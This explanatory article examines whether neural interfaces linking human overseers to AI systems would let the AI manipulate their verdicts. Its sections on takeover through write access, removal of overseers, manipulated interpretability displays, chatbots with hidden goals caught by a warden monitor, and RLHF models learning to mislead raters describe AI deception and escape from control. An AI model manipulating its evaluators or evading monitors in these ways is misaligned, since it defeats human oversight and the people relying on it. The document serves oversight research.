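# Neural interfaces between human overseers and AI systems: the risks of manipulation and attack

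## Overseers, neural interfaces and why independent feedback matters

A neural interface, also called a brain-computer interface (BCI), is a device that records from the nervous system, stimulates it, or both. Most people with a recording implant are paralysed or cannot speak, and they use it to move a cursor, type or talk through a synthetic voice. Some researchers and companies propose using neural interfaces to connect people directly to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, partly so that people can give those systems better feedback. AI developers rely on human feedback to train their systems and to decide whether to release a system or let it carry out an action. A direct link could let people express more in their feedback, but it could also give the AI a new way to influence them.

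An overseer, or evaluator, is a person whose judgements train, correct or approve an AI system. A linked overseer has a neural interface connected to the AI they are evaluating, while an unlinked overseer has only a screen and a keyboard.

### How human judgements train and check an AI

In the commonest training method, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second program, called a reward model, to the raters' choices. It assigns each answer a score r, and the usual version predicts the choice between answers A and B from the difference in their scores:

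P(raters prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The developers then train the AI to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

The reward model scores far more answers than any person reads, so errors in the ratings spread to answers that nobody has checked. Suppose raters would choose answer A over answer B 30% of the time without outside influence, but 60% of the time with it. The difference between the reward model's fitted scores, r(A) − r(B), then rises from about −0.85 to +0.41. Training that would have steered the AI away from answers like A now steers it towards them, including in conversations that no rater will see.

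Overseers also approve individual actions. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, may propose a payment or a change to a company's code and wait for a person to approve it. A single wrong decision can be enough to cause harm. Evaluators also test the whole system for dangerous behaviour before it is made public, and their findings influence whether that happens.

These verdicts are all measurements, and a measurement is useful only if what is being measured cannot set the result. If an AI can choose its own verdict, approval is weak evidence that its answer was good or its action safe.

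### Independence

An overseer has independence if, given the facts, her verdict does not depend on what the AI under evaluation wants the verdict to be. "Wants" need not imply feelings. It is shorthand for the outcome towards which the AI's behaviour tends, for instance because past training rewarded approval. Let V be the verdict, F the facts of the case (what the AI did and what would follow from it) and W the verdict that would serve the AI's aims. Independence is then the condition

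P(V | F, W) = P(V | F)

Once someone knows the facts, the verdict and the AI's aims give them no further information about each other.

If an AI always seeks approval, W has only one value, and the equation holds trivially even if the AI completely controls the overseer. The condition must therefore concern what would happen if the AI's aims changed while the facts stayed the same. An experimenter could approximate this by preparing two versions of a system, one that benefits from approval and one that benefits from rejection, and having both present the same work. If the two sets of verdicts differed, that would be evidence that the overseer had lost independence.

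Independence is also different from accuracy. An overseer who decides by tossing a coin is independent, but her feedback is useless. A rater who always favors long answers is inaccurate, and she also loses her independence once an AI pads poor work to exploit that preference. An AI can argue its case without compromising the overseer's independence, provided it would present the same evidence whichever verdict suited it. She loses that independence if the AI selects evidence to get the verdict it favors. An AI already has ample opportunity to do this through a screen, so an overseer without a neural interface is a baseline for comparison, but her independence is not guaranteed.

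Developers can protect themselves against individual mistakes by asking several people. If five overseers each judge correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in 94.2% of cases: three are right in 20.5%, four in 41.0% and all five in 32.8%. If a shared influence makes all five wrong in 10% of cases, the majority can be right only in the other 90%, and its accuracy falls to 0.9 × 94.2%, or 84.8%.

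The drop of nine points understates the harm. A panel of 101 such overseers would be right almost every time if their errors were independent, but under the shared influence no panel of any size can exceed 90% accuracy. Unanimity is also much weaker evidence under the shared influence, where about one unanimous verdict in four is wrong, compared with about one in a thousand when the five err independently. An AI that could choose when to exert the influence would target particular cases. If it misbehaved in exactly the 10% of cases it influenced, the panel would approve every instance of misbehaviour, and its average accuracy would still be 84.8%.

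### The parts and kinds of neural interface

A recording interface has a sensor, a decoder and an output. The sensor picks up electrical or other traces of neural activity. The decoder is a program that turns the recording into a command, a word or an estimate of a mental state. The output, such as a cursor or a synthetic voice, acts on the result. In *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Silverman describes how Neuralink's robot inserts flexible electrode threads into the brain, the threads feed an implant in the skull, and software translates activity associated with intended movements into computer commands. Some interfaces also have a stimulator, which sends signals to the brain.

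How much a neural interface requires the user to do deliberately matters for oversight. *Consent in flux*, a 2026 paper on informed consent for BCIs, distinguishes active interfaces, in which the user performs a mental task such as imagining a movement, from reactive ones, which work through attention to outside stimuli, and passive ones, which measure ongoing brain activity without voluntary effort. An overseer could use an active interface to give a deliberate verdict, but a passive one could pick up a response she never decided to give.

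Decoders have to learn what a person's signals mean, which takes a lot of data. Neuralink uses more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings to improve its decoders, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. In one experiment, the company moved a model from one participant to another and kept 99% of its weights (the learned numbers inside the model) frozen. Neuralink says the model still outperformed the second participant's existing decoder. This is good for patients who want a quick set-up, but it would be a worry for a panel of linked overseers, because five decoders that share nearly all their weights could also make the same errors.

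The least invasive common interface is electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. It needs no surgery, but the skull and scalp blur together the signals of very many neurons. Implanted electrodes are closer to the neurons. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) sorts them by whether they penetrate the cortex, lie on or near its surface, or sit inside a vein. Penetrating electrodes can record single neurons, but they have to enter the tissue. Surface electrodes record the combined activity of larger groups, which can still carry enough information to decode language. The trial reported in *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* used surface electrodes in three participants.

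Ultrasound can in principle both record and stimulate brain activity. Echoes from the brain show changes in blood volume, which follow neural activity with a delay, and focused beams can alter activity in deep regions without an electrode there. The skull weakens and distorts the waves, which makes it hard to record through intact bone. Merge Labs, a company that wants to link people with AI, nevertheless says ultrasound is part of its approach.

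One implant can also both record from the brain and stimulate it. The German company CorTec reports that a stroke patient controlled a computer by thought through the same hardware that stimulated the brain to aid recovery. Its chief executive said in Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that the company knew of no earlier documented case. This evidence comes from a single patient and is the company's own account.

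### Human implants in late 2026

Recording implants are still rare and mostly experimental. Xing and colleagues cite a count of 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023. Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant on 28 January 2024 (Vance, *The Merge*). The company had 12 implanted people in September 2025 and 21 trial participants at the end of January 2026 (Clubic, *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*). It claimed more than 30 in November 2026. That month the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the large study that normally precedes an application for sale, in people with the paralysing disease ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The permission covers only the trial, and the implant remains investigational. In the same month its competitor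 Synchron, which places electrodes in a vein, paused enrolment for its second-generation implant because of a problem with a connecting cable. Ten volunteers had used the first generation (*Имплант для управления компьютером силой мысли не прошёл первые испытания*, 2026). China has gone furthest commercially. Its regulators approved the NEO implant, which rests on the brain's protective outer layer and drives a robotic glove, on 13 March 2026 after tests on 32 patients, and surgeons in Shanghai placed the first commercial one in July (China Daily, 2026, *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients*). Implants that stimulate the brain are far more common. Deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease and other disorders, has reached more than 244,000 patients since 1997 (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust*). Neuralink's own stimulating implant for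 blind people, Blindsight, had not yet been implanted in anyone when Clubic reported on it.

No one is known to have overseen a frontier AI, meaning one of the most capable general systems of its day, through a neural interface. The closest case is a Neuralink prototype that engineers tested in a 72-hour session at the home of a man with ALS. He imagines the words "Hey, Neuralink" and then formulates a task, and the AI agent Grok takes control of the computer's operating system to carry it out, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). Neuralink tested the prototype with this one participant and has published no detailed figures on its accuracy or reliability, according to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026).

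The man gives Grok orders but does not rate its answers for training or judge whether it is safe, so he is a user and not a linked overseer. Making him an overseer would take little change in hardware, though. A channel that can carry "order my dinner" can also carry "yes, go ahead", and if an agent waited for that approval before each risky step, the person giving it would be an overseer.

### Four changes that a link could make

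**Reading the overseer's reactions.** Through a screen, an AI receives what an overseer types or clicks and perhaps how long she takes. Read access, the ability to obtain recordings of her neural activity or a decoder's interpretation of them, could also reveal surprise, doubt or a brief shift of attention that she never meant to report. This makes the link attractive, because neural feedback such as a decoded response to an error might correct an AI where a deliberate rating would miss the fault. But an AI that can track her doubt can also learn which wording reduces it, whether or not the work has improved. Keeping the recordings from the AI would only partly help, because if developers turn the signals into a reward and train on it, the AI still learns indirectly what produces a favourable response.

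**Brain stimulation bypasses the senses.** A device with write access can change a person's neural activity by electrical, magnetic or ultrasonic stimulation. An overseer can reread a misleading sentence, show it to a colleague or keep it for an audit, but stimulation leaves her nothing comparable to inspect unless the device logs it. One form of write access already works over long periods. Xing and colleagues describe five people who received more than 170 million pulses in the cortex over two to ten years. The pulses evoked sensations of touch, and on 53 occasions a sensation continued after the stimulation had stopped, mostly for less than ten seconds. These sessions were closely monitored and had preset limits, and separate experiments would be needed to test whether stimulation can change a person's judgement.

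In a closed loop, a system measures a person's response and uses it to choose what it does to the person next. Ordinary feedback training is already a slow closed loop. As an illustration, an overseer who rates one answer every 30 seconds gives the AI 120 responses an hour, while an interface that delivered one usable reaction a second would give it 3,600. More trials per hour mean a quicker search for whatever influences a particular person. Nobody has to design the system to manipulate, since one that adapts during the session and gains from approval could learn to do so by trial and error. The loop doesn't need a stimulator either, because an EEG headset can measure the person's responses and a screen can influence them. Implant research already uses closed loops for benign purposes. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, a 2026 study with four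 paralysed men, concerns the use of brain activity from before an error to dampen the error.

An overseer's verdict can be altered between her brain and the record, even when her judgement is sound. Decoders make mistakes without any attacker, and one participant in Neuralink's speech trial had an error rate of 5.8% in his first week of use. Random errors of that kind do not favour the AI, so the feedback remains independent. It would lose that independence if the errors leaned towards approval, whether because of an intruder, a decoder that guesses the likeliest answer, or the AI under evaluation, if it had a hand in the decoding. Users of Neuralink's system previously pressed a physical button to start and stop the decoding of speech, but the new prototype infers from brain activity when they intend to speak. This helps people who are losing the use of their hands, but if an overseer used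 it, a program would decide which of her thoughts count as a verdict. She could catch a wrong entry by reading it back, provided that the display matches the record, and correct it on a keyboard if she can use her hands. If she communicates only through the implant, she would have to send the correction through the same decoder that made the mistake.

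## Proposals to link people to AI, and the first objections

In 2021 the philosopher Robert Long sorted proposals to connect people to AI into three aims: enhancement, which would make people more capable; merge, which would join a person and an AI; and alignment aid, which would help developers make AI systems act as people intend. The first two need a device that both reads from and writes to the brain, and Long expected them to require breakthroughs in implants. An alignment aid only needs to read from the brain, and a headset might be enough.

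### Merging with an AI

Tim Urban's 2017 article for Wait But Why, *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, sets out Elon Musk's reasons for founding Neuralink. Musk describes the mind as having two layers, the limbic system, which supplies hunger and other drives, and the cortex, which does most of the thinking. In his view, phones and computers already act as a third, digital layer, but they exchange information with the brain only through fingers, eyes and ears. An implant would let more information through and connect the brain to an AI. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* reported that Musk expected healthy people to be getting implants as computer interfaces within eight to ten years, and predicted that this would not happen. The ten years end in 2027, and Neuralink's device is still in trials with patients.

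Urban came to think the third layer would feel like part of the self. Someone who got an answer from the AI would say she had worked it out, and a disagreement with the AI would seem like an argument with herself: "The debate will feel like thinking." But an overseer has to know which of her thoughts came from the system she is judging. Suppose she is undecided about whether an action is safe, then the AI calls it safe and her own hunch agrees. If each is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the odds that the action is safe are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. If the hunch came from the AI, she has only one source, and the probability should stay at 80%. If the AI would have called the action safe in any case, she has no new evidence and should remain undecided.

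*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), by the pseudonymous writer niplav, collects arguments for and against such links. niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience, rejects the comparison with the limbic system because the limbic system is not an optimiser with different goals from the cortex and greater intelligence. A later forum post, *Alignment as Neural Integration*, keeps the comparison but adds a condition. It describes a brain network that keeps reasoning responsive to the body's needs and values, and notes that an interface that only transmits messages does not do this. A fluent but wrong answer could then get past the person without anything registering a conflict, and more bandwidth would not fix that.

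Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, based his case for a merger on rivalry rather than speed. In *The Merge* (2017), he reasons that two species which both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so a merger is probably the best case. He counts close friendship with a chatbot as one form of merger, so surgery is not required. The weak step is his inference that joining people to AI would bring their goals into agreement. Altman wants "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", but a physical connection would not make an AI care about people's well-being, and an AI that did care would already be aligned.

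Altman also thinks the merger has begun. He writes that phones direct what people do and feeds determine how they feel, and he admits that he finds it very hard to resist what the algorithms push him to do. People are already losing independence to these programs through a screen, and the programs are far weaker than the ones he expects. Yet he does not explain in the essay how an AI might manipulate someone through electrodes, or what would protect that person.

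### Better feedback from the brain

Long made a more modest proposal, which was to use brain recordings as an aid to alignment. A person who answers questions at a keyboard for half an hour produces little data, and a recording of her brain might add information about how she reached her answers. Long applied this idea to two methods of training AI, debate and amplification.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, and developers reward the one that persuades her. Proponents hope that a judge who could not find the answer alone can still recognise when one debater exposes a flaw in the other's case. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts and passes them to copies of an AI. Developers then train a new model on the result, and that model becomes the assistant for the next round. In the imitative version, the model learns to reproduce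 the answers of the person and her assistants. In the approval-based version, it learns to give answers that she rates highly with their help. Long suggested recording the person's brain activity alongside the answers in imitative amplification, and using her decoded reaction as a richer approval signal in debate and approval-based amplification.

It is uncertain how much richer feedback from a BCI would be. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and a rating from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who commented on Long's proposal, suggested that a BCI might give separate scores for approval, disgust, amusement and other reactions that nobody could introspect on all at once. Fifteen independent ten-point scales could carry almost 50 bits. The usable amount would be much smaller, because real reactions overlap and recordings are noisy. Byrnes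 also pointed out that several of the relevant regions lie deep in the brain, and someone would have to train a decoder to match signals to feelings. Long left open whether a BCI would beat a finer rating scale, and he noted that pupil size, heart rate and facial expression could supply similar information without one.

He did not discuss what a debater might do with the richer signal. If developers reward a decoded feeling of conviction, they train the debater to produce that feeling in the judge, whether or not its argument is true. Rewarding a typed verdict has the same weakness, but the judge has a chance to overrule her first reaction before she types it.

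Long also considered value learning, in which an AI infers from people's behaviour what they care about. Brain recordings might rule out some of the possible answers. niplav doubts that the brain stores final goals in a form that a system could separate from habits and means. A further difficulty, raised in another comment on Long's post, is that an AI designed to defer to a person because it is unsure what she wants may stop accepting correction once it can predict her accurately. Better data could therefore make it less obedient.

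Using the brain as a source of reward came up again at a two-hour workshop attended by 16 researchers and specialists. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* groups their ideas into six clusters: extracting human knowledge through BCIs, enhancing people in general, studying how people form values, "cyborgism" (interleaving human and AI thought), emulating whole brains on computers, and creating a reward signal. In a closed-loop version of the last idea, a person's thoughts become the live reward for an AI agent, and wide adoption lets the AI test how people respond to hypothetical actions. The summary warns that an AI able to influence someone's decisions directly could compromise her autonomy, but only in a footnote about cyborgism.

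Participants ranked the clusters, and the ones they expected to help most were also the ones they considered least feasible and slowest to develop. Cyborgism was an exception, because they rated it difficult but did not expect a large benefit. These rankings are the opinions of small, self-selected groups. Nobody joined the group on cost, so the organisers filled in that ranking.

The hardware requirements help explain the pessimism. According to a comment under the workshop's summary, the Utah array, an implant with penetrating electrodes, destroys about 200 neurons for each one it records. The comment also cites an estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 7.4 years. At that rate, going from 10,000 neurons to the roughly 100 billion in a human brain would take 23 doublings, or about 170 years. Collecting a reward signal requires much simpler hardware.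 Another comment proposed using simple EEG, or even a watch that takes skin measurements, to detect coarse reactions of disgust or fear in several people, and suggested that these might be more trustworthy than feedback from another AI. Thorsten Zander makes a related case for passive interfaces in Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here’s how*. An involuntary reaction is hard for a person to fake, but it may still be easy for an AI to provoke.

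### Merge Labs and alignment by integration

Altman has since co-founded a company, Merge Labs, to build the link. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reported the funding in January, and OpenAI took part in the round. Merge Labs wants to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes. It published no timetable for clinical trials at its launch and said it would "think in decades rather than years", according to TechInformed.

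OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) justifies the investment on the grounds that computing becomes more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express intent. OpenAI expects AI to interpret that intent, adapt to the individual and cope with limited and noisy signals. A good guess is helpful when someone is ordering a taxi, but when an overseer is deciding whether to approve a risky action, the AI's guess could replace her decision. This risk grows as the signal gets noisier, because the AI has to guess more. The post does not discuss manipulation or the oversight of AI. If OpenAI ever had its models evaluated through Merge's devices, it would have a financial interest in both the models and the devices used to test them.

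Pugnet (2026), in *Phase Lock*, makes the broadest claim for BCIs as a way to align AI. Much like Musk, he starts from the observation that AI is becoming more capable while people still direct it through keyboards, screens and clicks. He contrasts "alignment-by-control", which constrains a machine from outside, with "alignment-by-integration", which couples human values and intentions to it directly. He argues that control may hold for the next few years but only integration will last, and that people have a short time to set its terms. BCIs would help by showing how the brain works, as a model for an aligned intelligence, by supplying training signals, and by widening the channel between person and machine.

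Coupling a person to an AI does not determine which one adapts to the other. Pugnet takes his title from physics and electronics, where an oscillator matches its rhythm to an external force or a circuit follows a master reference. A person and an AI could end up in perfect agreement because the AI had learned her values or because she had adopted the AI's. The second outcome is a failure for an overseer, and agreement alone would not reveal it. Pugnet does devote a chapter to what could go wrong with mind reading at scale.

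An AI might change its overseer without aiming to. In a 2015 survey quoted in the discussion of niplav's post, Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that connecting a brain to programs very unlike it could substantially change how the brain works, and that even smaller differences could lead a person to adopt "cyborg values" that differ from ordinary human ones.

### Takeover through write access

niplav's most alarming objection concerns an AI with harmful goals that its developers have confined to computers. Write access to someone's nervous system would make it easier for the AI to hijack her and have her start more copies of it elsewhere, for instance on machines with more computing power. Restricting the link to a few bits and particular brain regions might not prevent this, niplav argues, because the brain is not modular. It would also make the link less useful.

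The argument holds only if stimulation can produce specific beliefs or actions, the AI can discover which pulses do so in a particular person's brain, and the device lets the AI choose those pulses. The cortical implants described earlier evoked sensations of touch under preset limits, which is very far from making someone copy a program.

But an AI under evaluation only has to turn an overseer's no into a yes, which requires much less than a hijacking. That change is one bit, so a limit of a few bits per decision wouldn't prevent it. If stimulation raised an overseer's approval rate for bad actions from 10% to 15%, nobody watching her would see anything like a takeover. An auditor would need to compare nearly 700 of her decisions on bad actions with stimulation and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% significance level.

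niplav supports the takeover argument with a claim about evolution. People have always had to deal with others who tried to manipulate them, so they have arguably evolved some resistance to attacks through speech and text. The brain had no comparable reason to evolve resistance to an adversary working directly on its neurons.

The claim is plausible, but less follows from it than first appears. Parasites and plant toxins have attacked nervous systems throughout evolution, although they do not adjust to one person's reactions from second to second. Even if people have no defence, an attacker must still work out which signals to send, and a pattern of pulses that sways one person might do nothing to another, whereas a written lie can work on anyone who knows the language. Evolution has not made people especially hard to deceive in writing either, so the difference in risk between the two routes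 could be smaller than niplav supposes. There is no direct evidence. *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, from the MIT Media Lab, calls the risks to human agency profound but considers empirical study infeasible while the technology is so immature.

### Inspection tools and the incentive to remove the overseer

An AI might also manipulate people through interpretability tools, which researchers use to display what happens inside a neural network. niplav imagines an AI that understands such a tool and human psychology well enough to change its own weights so that the display influences the person reading it. The display might, for example, suggest that the AI is suffering because it cannot interact freely with the world.

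This requires an AI that can control its own internals, and developers do not normally let a model edit its weights. Training might still have a similar effect if developers repeatedly selected the systems that looked best under inspection. niplav acknowledges that the problem also arises without a BCI. A neural link would add to it, because an AI with read access to the overseer's brain could learn which displays influence her. That knowledge would also work against one of the benefits niplav lists, that a linked person might follow an AI's reasoning in real time and spot attempts to hide information in it.

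niplav's next objection is that a misaligned AI would have reason to remove any person merged with it. Someone who can change the AI's plans or goals makes it less likely to get what it is trying to maximise, so getting rid of her helps with almost any goal. Merging would then be useful only if the AI were already aligned or did not maximise anything. Carl Shulman, whose comment niplav's readers quote, similarly considers it dubious to create aligned AI through BCIs, because the plan basically requires an aligned AI to link with, which makes the link superfluous.

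Much depends on the assumption that the AI is a maximiser. niplav adopts it for convenience, because there are no satisfactory mathematical descriptions of the alternatives, and this is not evidence about how AI systems behave. Shulman's point is also weaker against alignment aids, since those supply feedback during training and do not need a finished, aligned system.

For an overseer linked to an AI, corruption is a more serious worry than removal, because the AI may gain more by controlling her verdicts. Her approval can release a payment or let a system go into use. If the AI removed her, it would lose that approval and probably raise an alarm. By controlling her verdicts instead, it would escape oversight and also have the use of her authority.

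People might also remove the human from a human-AI pair for commercial reasons. Once an AI is better than a person at most of a task, the person slows the pair down, and niplav thinks systems without a human could outcompete those with one. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Ray Kurzweil's view that connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace with advanced AI for only a couple more decades.

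### Is a link only faster?

niplav's central objection is less dramatic. A person at a keyboard can probably already perform every operation that a person with a BCI could, such as giving feedback or examining a neural network. A link would let her do the same things faster. If it made her twice as effective, an AI that became twice as capable would cancel the gain.

If the work an overseer has to check doubles every T months, and a link makes her k times as fast, the advantage lasts T × log₂ k months. With a doubling time of six months, a twofold speed-up lasts six months and a tenfold one about 20. A constant speed-up could still matter if people used those months to find a better method. After weighing the arguments, niplav remained sceptical but raised the expected value of BCI research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, while admitting to not having thought much about the number.

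The premise also fails for reactions that an overseer does not know she has, since she cannot type them in. Alignment aids depend on signals of these reactions, so they would provide a new kind of information, which may or may not prove useful.

The speed objection, that a link adds nothing new in kind, is consistent with the takeover objection, that a link adds a new danger. The first is about what a person can do to a computer, and the second is about what a computer can do to a person. An overseer can already give any command with a keyboard, but an AI cannot directly stimulate her neurons through a screen. On niplav's premises, a two-way link would give the overseer a temporary advantage and the AI a new means of influence.

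niplav concedes that a read-only link would raise no concern about takeover, except that AI systems would learn about human psychology more quickly. That speed may be reason enough for concern. Suppose an AI is looking for the most persuasive of 1,000 ways to present its work to one overseer, and has to try each of them 20 times. At 120 typed ratings an hour, the search takes 167 hours, or about four working weeks. At 3,600 decoded reactions an hour, it takes less than six hours. A developer who replaced the overseer every week would interrupt the slow search but not the fast one.

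In this example, the link makes the AI's search 30 times as fast, so the AI gains far more than the overseer if the link only doubles the overseer's own pace. This advantage depends on signal quality and would disappear if decoded reactions were so noisy that the AI needed 30 times as many trials. Experiments on decoded neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their own brain activity without stimulation, offer some evidence on what a read-only link can do.

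AE Studio, a company that works on both BCIs and AI alignment, has proposed using neural signals as a reward for training AI, because they may reveal more about what a person intends. Its proposal warned that BCIs could also give AI systems information useful for manipulation, including information about mental processes of which people themselves are unaware. The company later conceded to a critic that the same signals could be used to trick the evaluator more effectively, but said that existing methods already have this problem to a lesser extent. It says that any such research programme must have a convincing plan for avoiding these risks, and that the approach is not viable if they are unavoidable.

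Part of AE Studio's answer is that it can develop BCIs more carefully than large technology companies because it funds the work from its other business and has less need of quick profits. Another commenter replied that the channel's bandwidth and noise may be what matters, regardless of who builds it. That reply is persuasive when the AI is under evaluation, because its reward does not depend on the headset maker's motives.

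## How much an AI can already influence an evaluator through a screen

AE Studio conceded that existing feedback methods already let an AI trick its evaluators. A neural link adds risk only if it lets an AI do more than it can already do with text on a screen, so the size of the existing problem matters. The strongest experiments on text are about political persuasion rather than oversight, and those closest to oversight are smaller or disputed.

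### AI against expert human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

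All the human persuaders except the ordinary members of the public competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the ten issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
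| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect varied slightly between studies, so the rows do not all add up to the same total. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was not statistically significant. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the persuader group.

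The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI without those limits produced 294 words in under a second. The number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. A participant who tried to check all 37 claims within 14 minutes would have had 23 seconds for each, with no time left to read or reply.

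Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A developer could protect overseers by limiting how much and how fast an AI writes, but the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

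The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence relative to the control group, and canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is somewhat reassuring about an election next year, but an AI asking an overseer to approve a payment needs her to stay persuaded only until she approves it, and her approval can take effect within seconds.

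How far these results apply to oversight is uncertain. Participants gave opinions on policy questions, which have no agreed answers to check against, whereas an overseer judging a program can run it. The overseer may also know more about the subject, although knowledge helped only a little in these experiments. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the less informed. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, so the results show its ability to do so but not how it would behave when someone is evaluating it.

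### Hidden goals and a second AI that gives warnings

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions in which one option was better for the person deciding. Each of 120 people went through four scenarios with a chatbot, which had a hidden goal in two of them. It might try to get the weaker of two candidates hired, or steer the person into an investment fund that paid the broker a high fee. One scenario resembled approving an AI agent's actions. A coding agent helped the user set up a website, and its hidden goal was to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory.

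People made the choice the chatbot was steering them toward in 65.4% of decisions. This overstates its influence, because it includes people who would have made the same choice anyway. A more informative comparison is with a second group, for whom another AI, called a warden, read the conversation and privately warned the person when it detected manipulation. The rate in that group was 30.4%. It was 39 percentage points lower with the warden in the file-access scenario, but only 19 points lower in the hiring scenario, where the difference was not statistically significant.

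The warden was a weaker model than the chatbot and could see only the conversation, not the chatbot's private reasoning, yet it halved the chatbot's success. However, people working with an honest assistant made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often when a warden was present. In the hiring scenario, the warden too often misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the person.

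### Raters misled by the models they rate

In these experiments, researchers gave the chatbots their goals. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, instead asked whether a model could learn to mislead simply because its developers rewarded it for human approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the reward-model training described earlier.

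"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" reports an experiment in which 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and ten student programmers had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could test. After training on rewards meant to imitate human approval, the models were barely more accurate, but the raters accepted more of their mistakes. The share of wrong answers about passages that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For faulty programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models backed wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments, and wrote hard-to-read programs that passed the raters' own tests. The raters spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so they had not become lazier.

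The experiment became a standard illustration of how human feedback can go wrong, but *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describes serious flaws in its training set-up. The code cut the passages so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward model did not receive the passage. The model therefore had little chance of earning a reward through accuracy, though it could still earn one with an answer that sounded right.

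Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reward models used with passages, with a newer language model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was gaming its reward. They did not repeat the part with human raters or the programming experiment, in which the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The original paper's first author replied that the passages were left out deliberately, because human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole text either. The critics object that the paper does not mention this and that those judges had other help.

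The human results are still informative, because the raters in the original experiment did have the passage in front of them and accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the trained models. It is uncertain whether ordinary training makes models this misleading. The flawed set-up suggests that it might when a task is too hard for the AI to get right and too hard for the reward model to check. Some of the work that most needs oversight could fit that description. Even the critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

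Evaluators can partly mislead themselves. In the evaluations analysed in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people trusted fluent, well-organised answers, skimmed them, and filled in gaps or explained away contradictions. When a model lacked the information and offered a related event or a similar policy instead, they rarely marked it down. An AI trained on such ratings would have little incentive to admit ignorance.

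### Ten bits a second

Musk's case for a neural link, described earlier, treats the slow exchange of information between people and computers as the main problem. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Estimates for other activities range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects.

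Each colour-sensitive cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, and an eye has around six million of them, so together they can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second. That is roughly 100 million times the rate of human behaviour, which is about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about the same rate as behaviour, and could just as well use a telephone.

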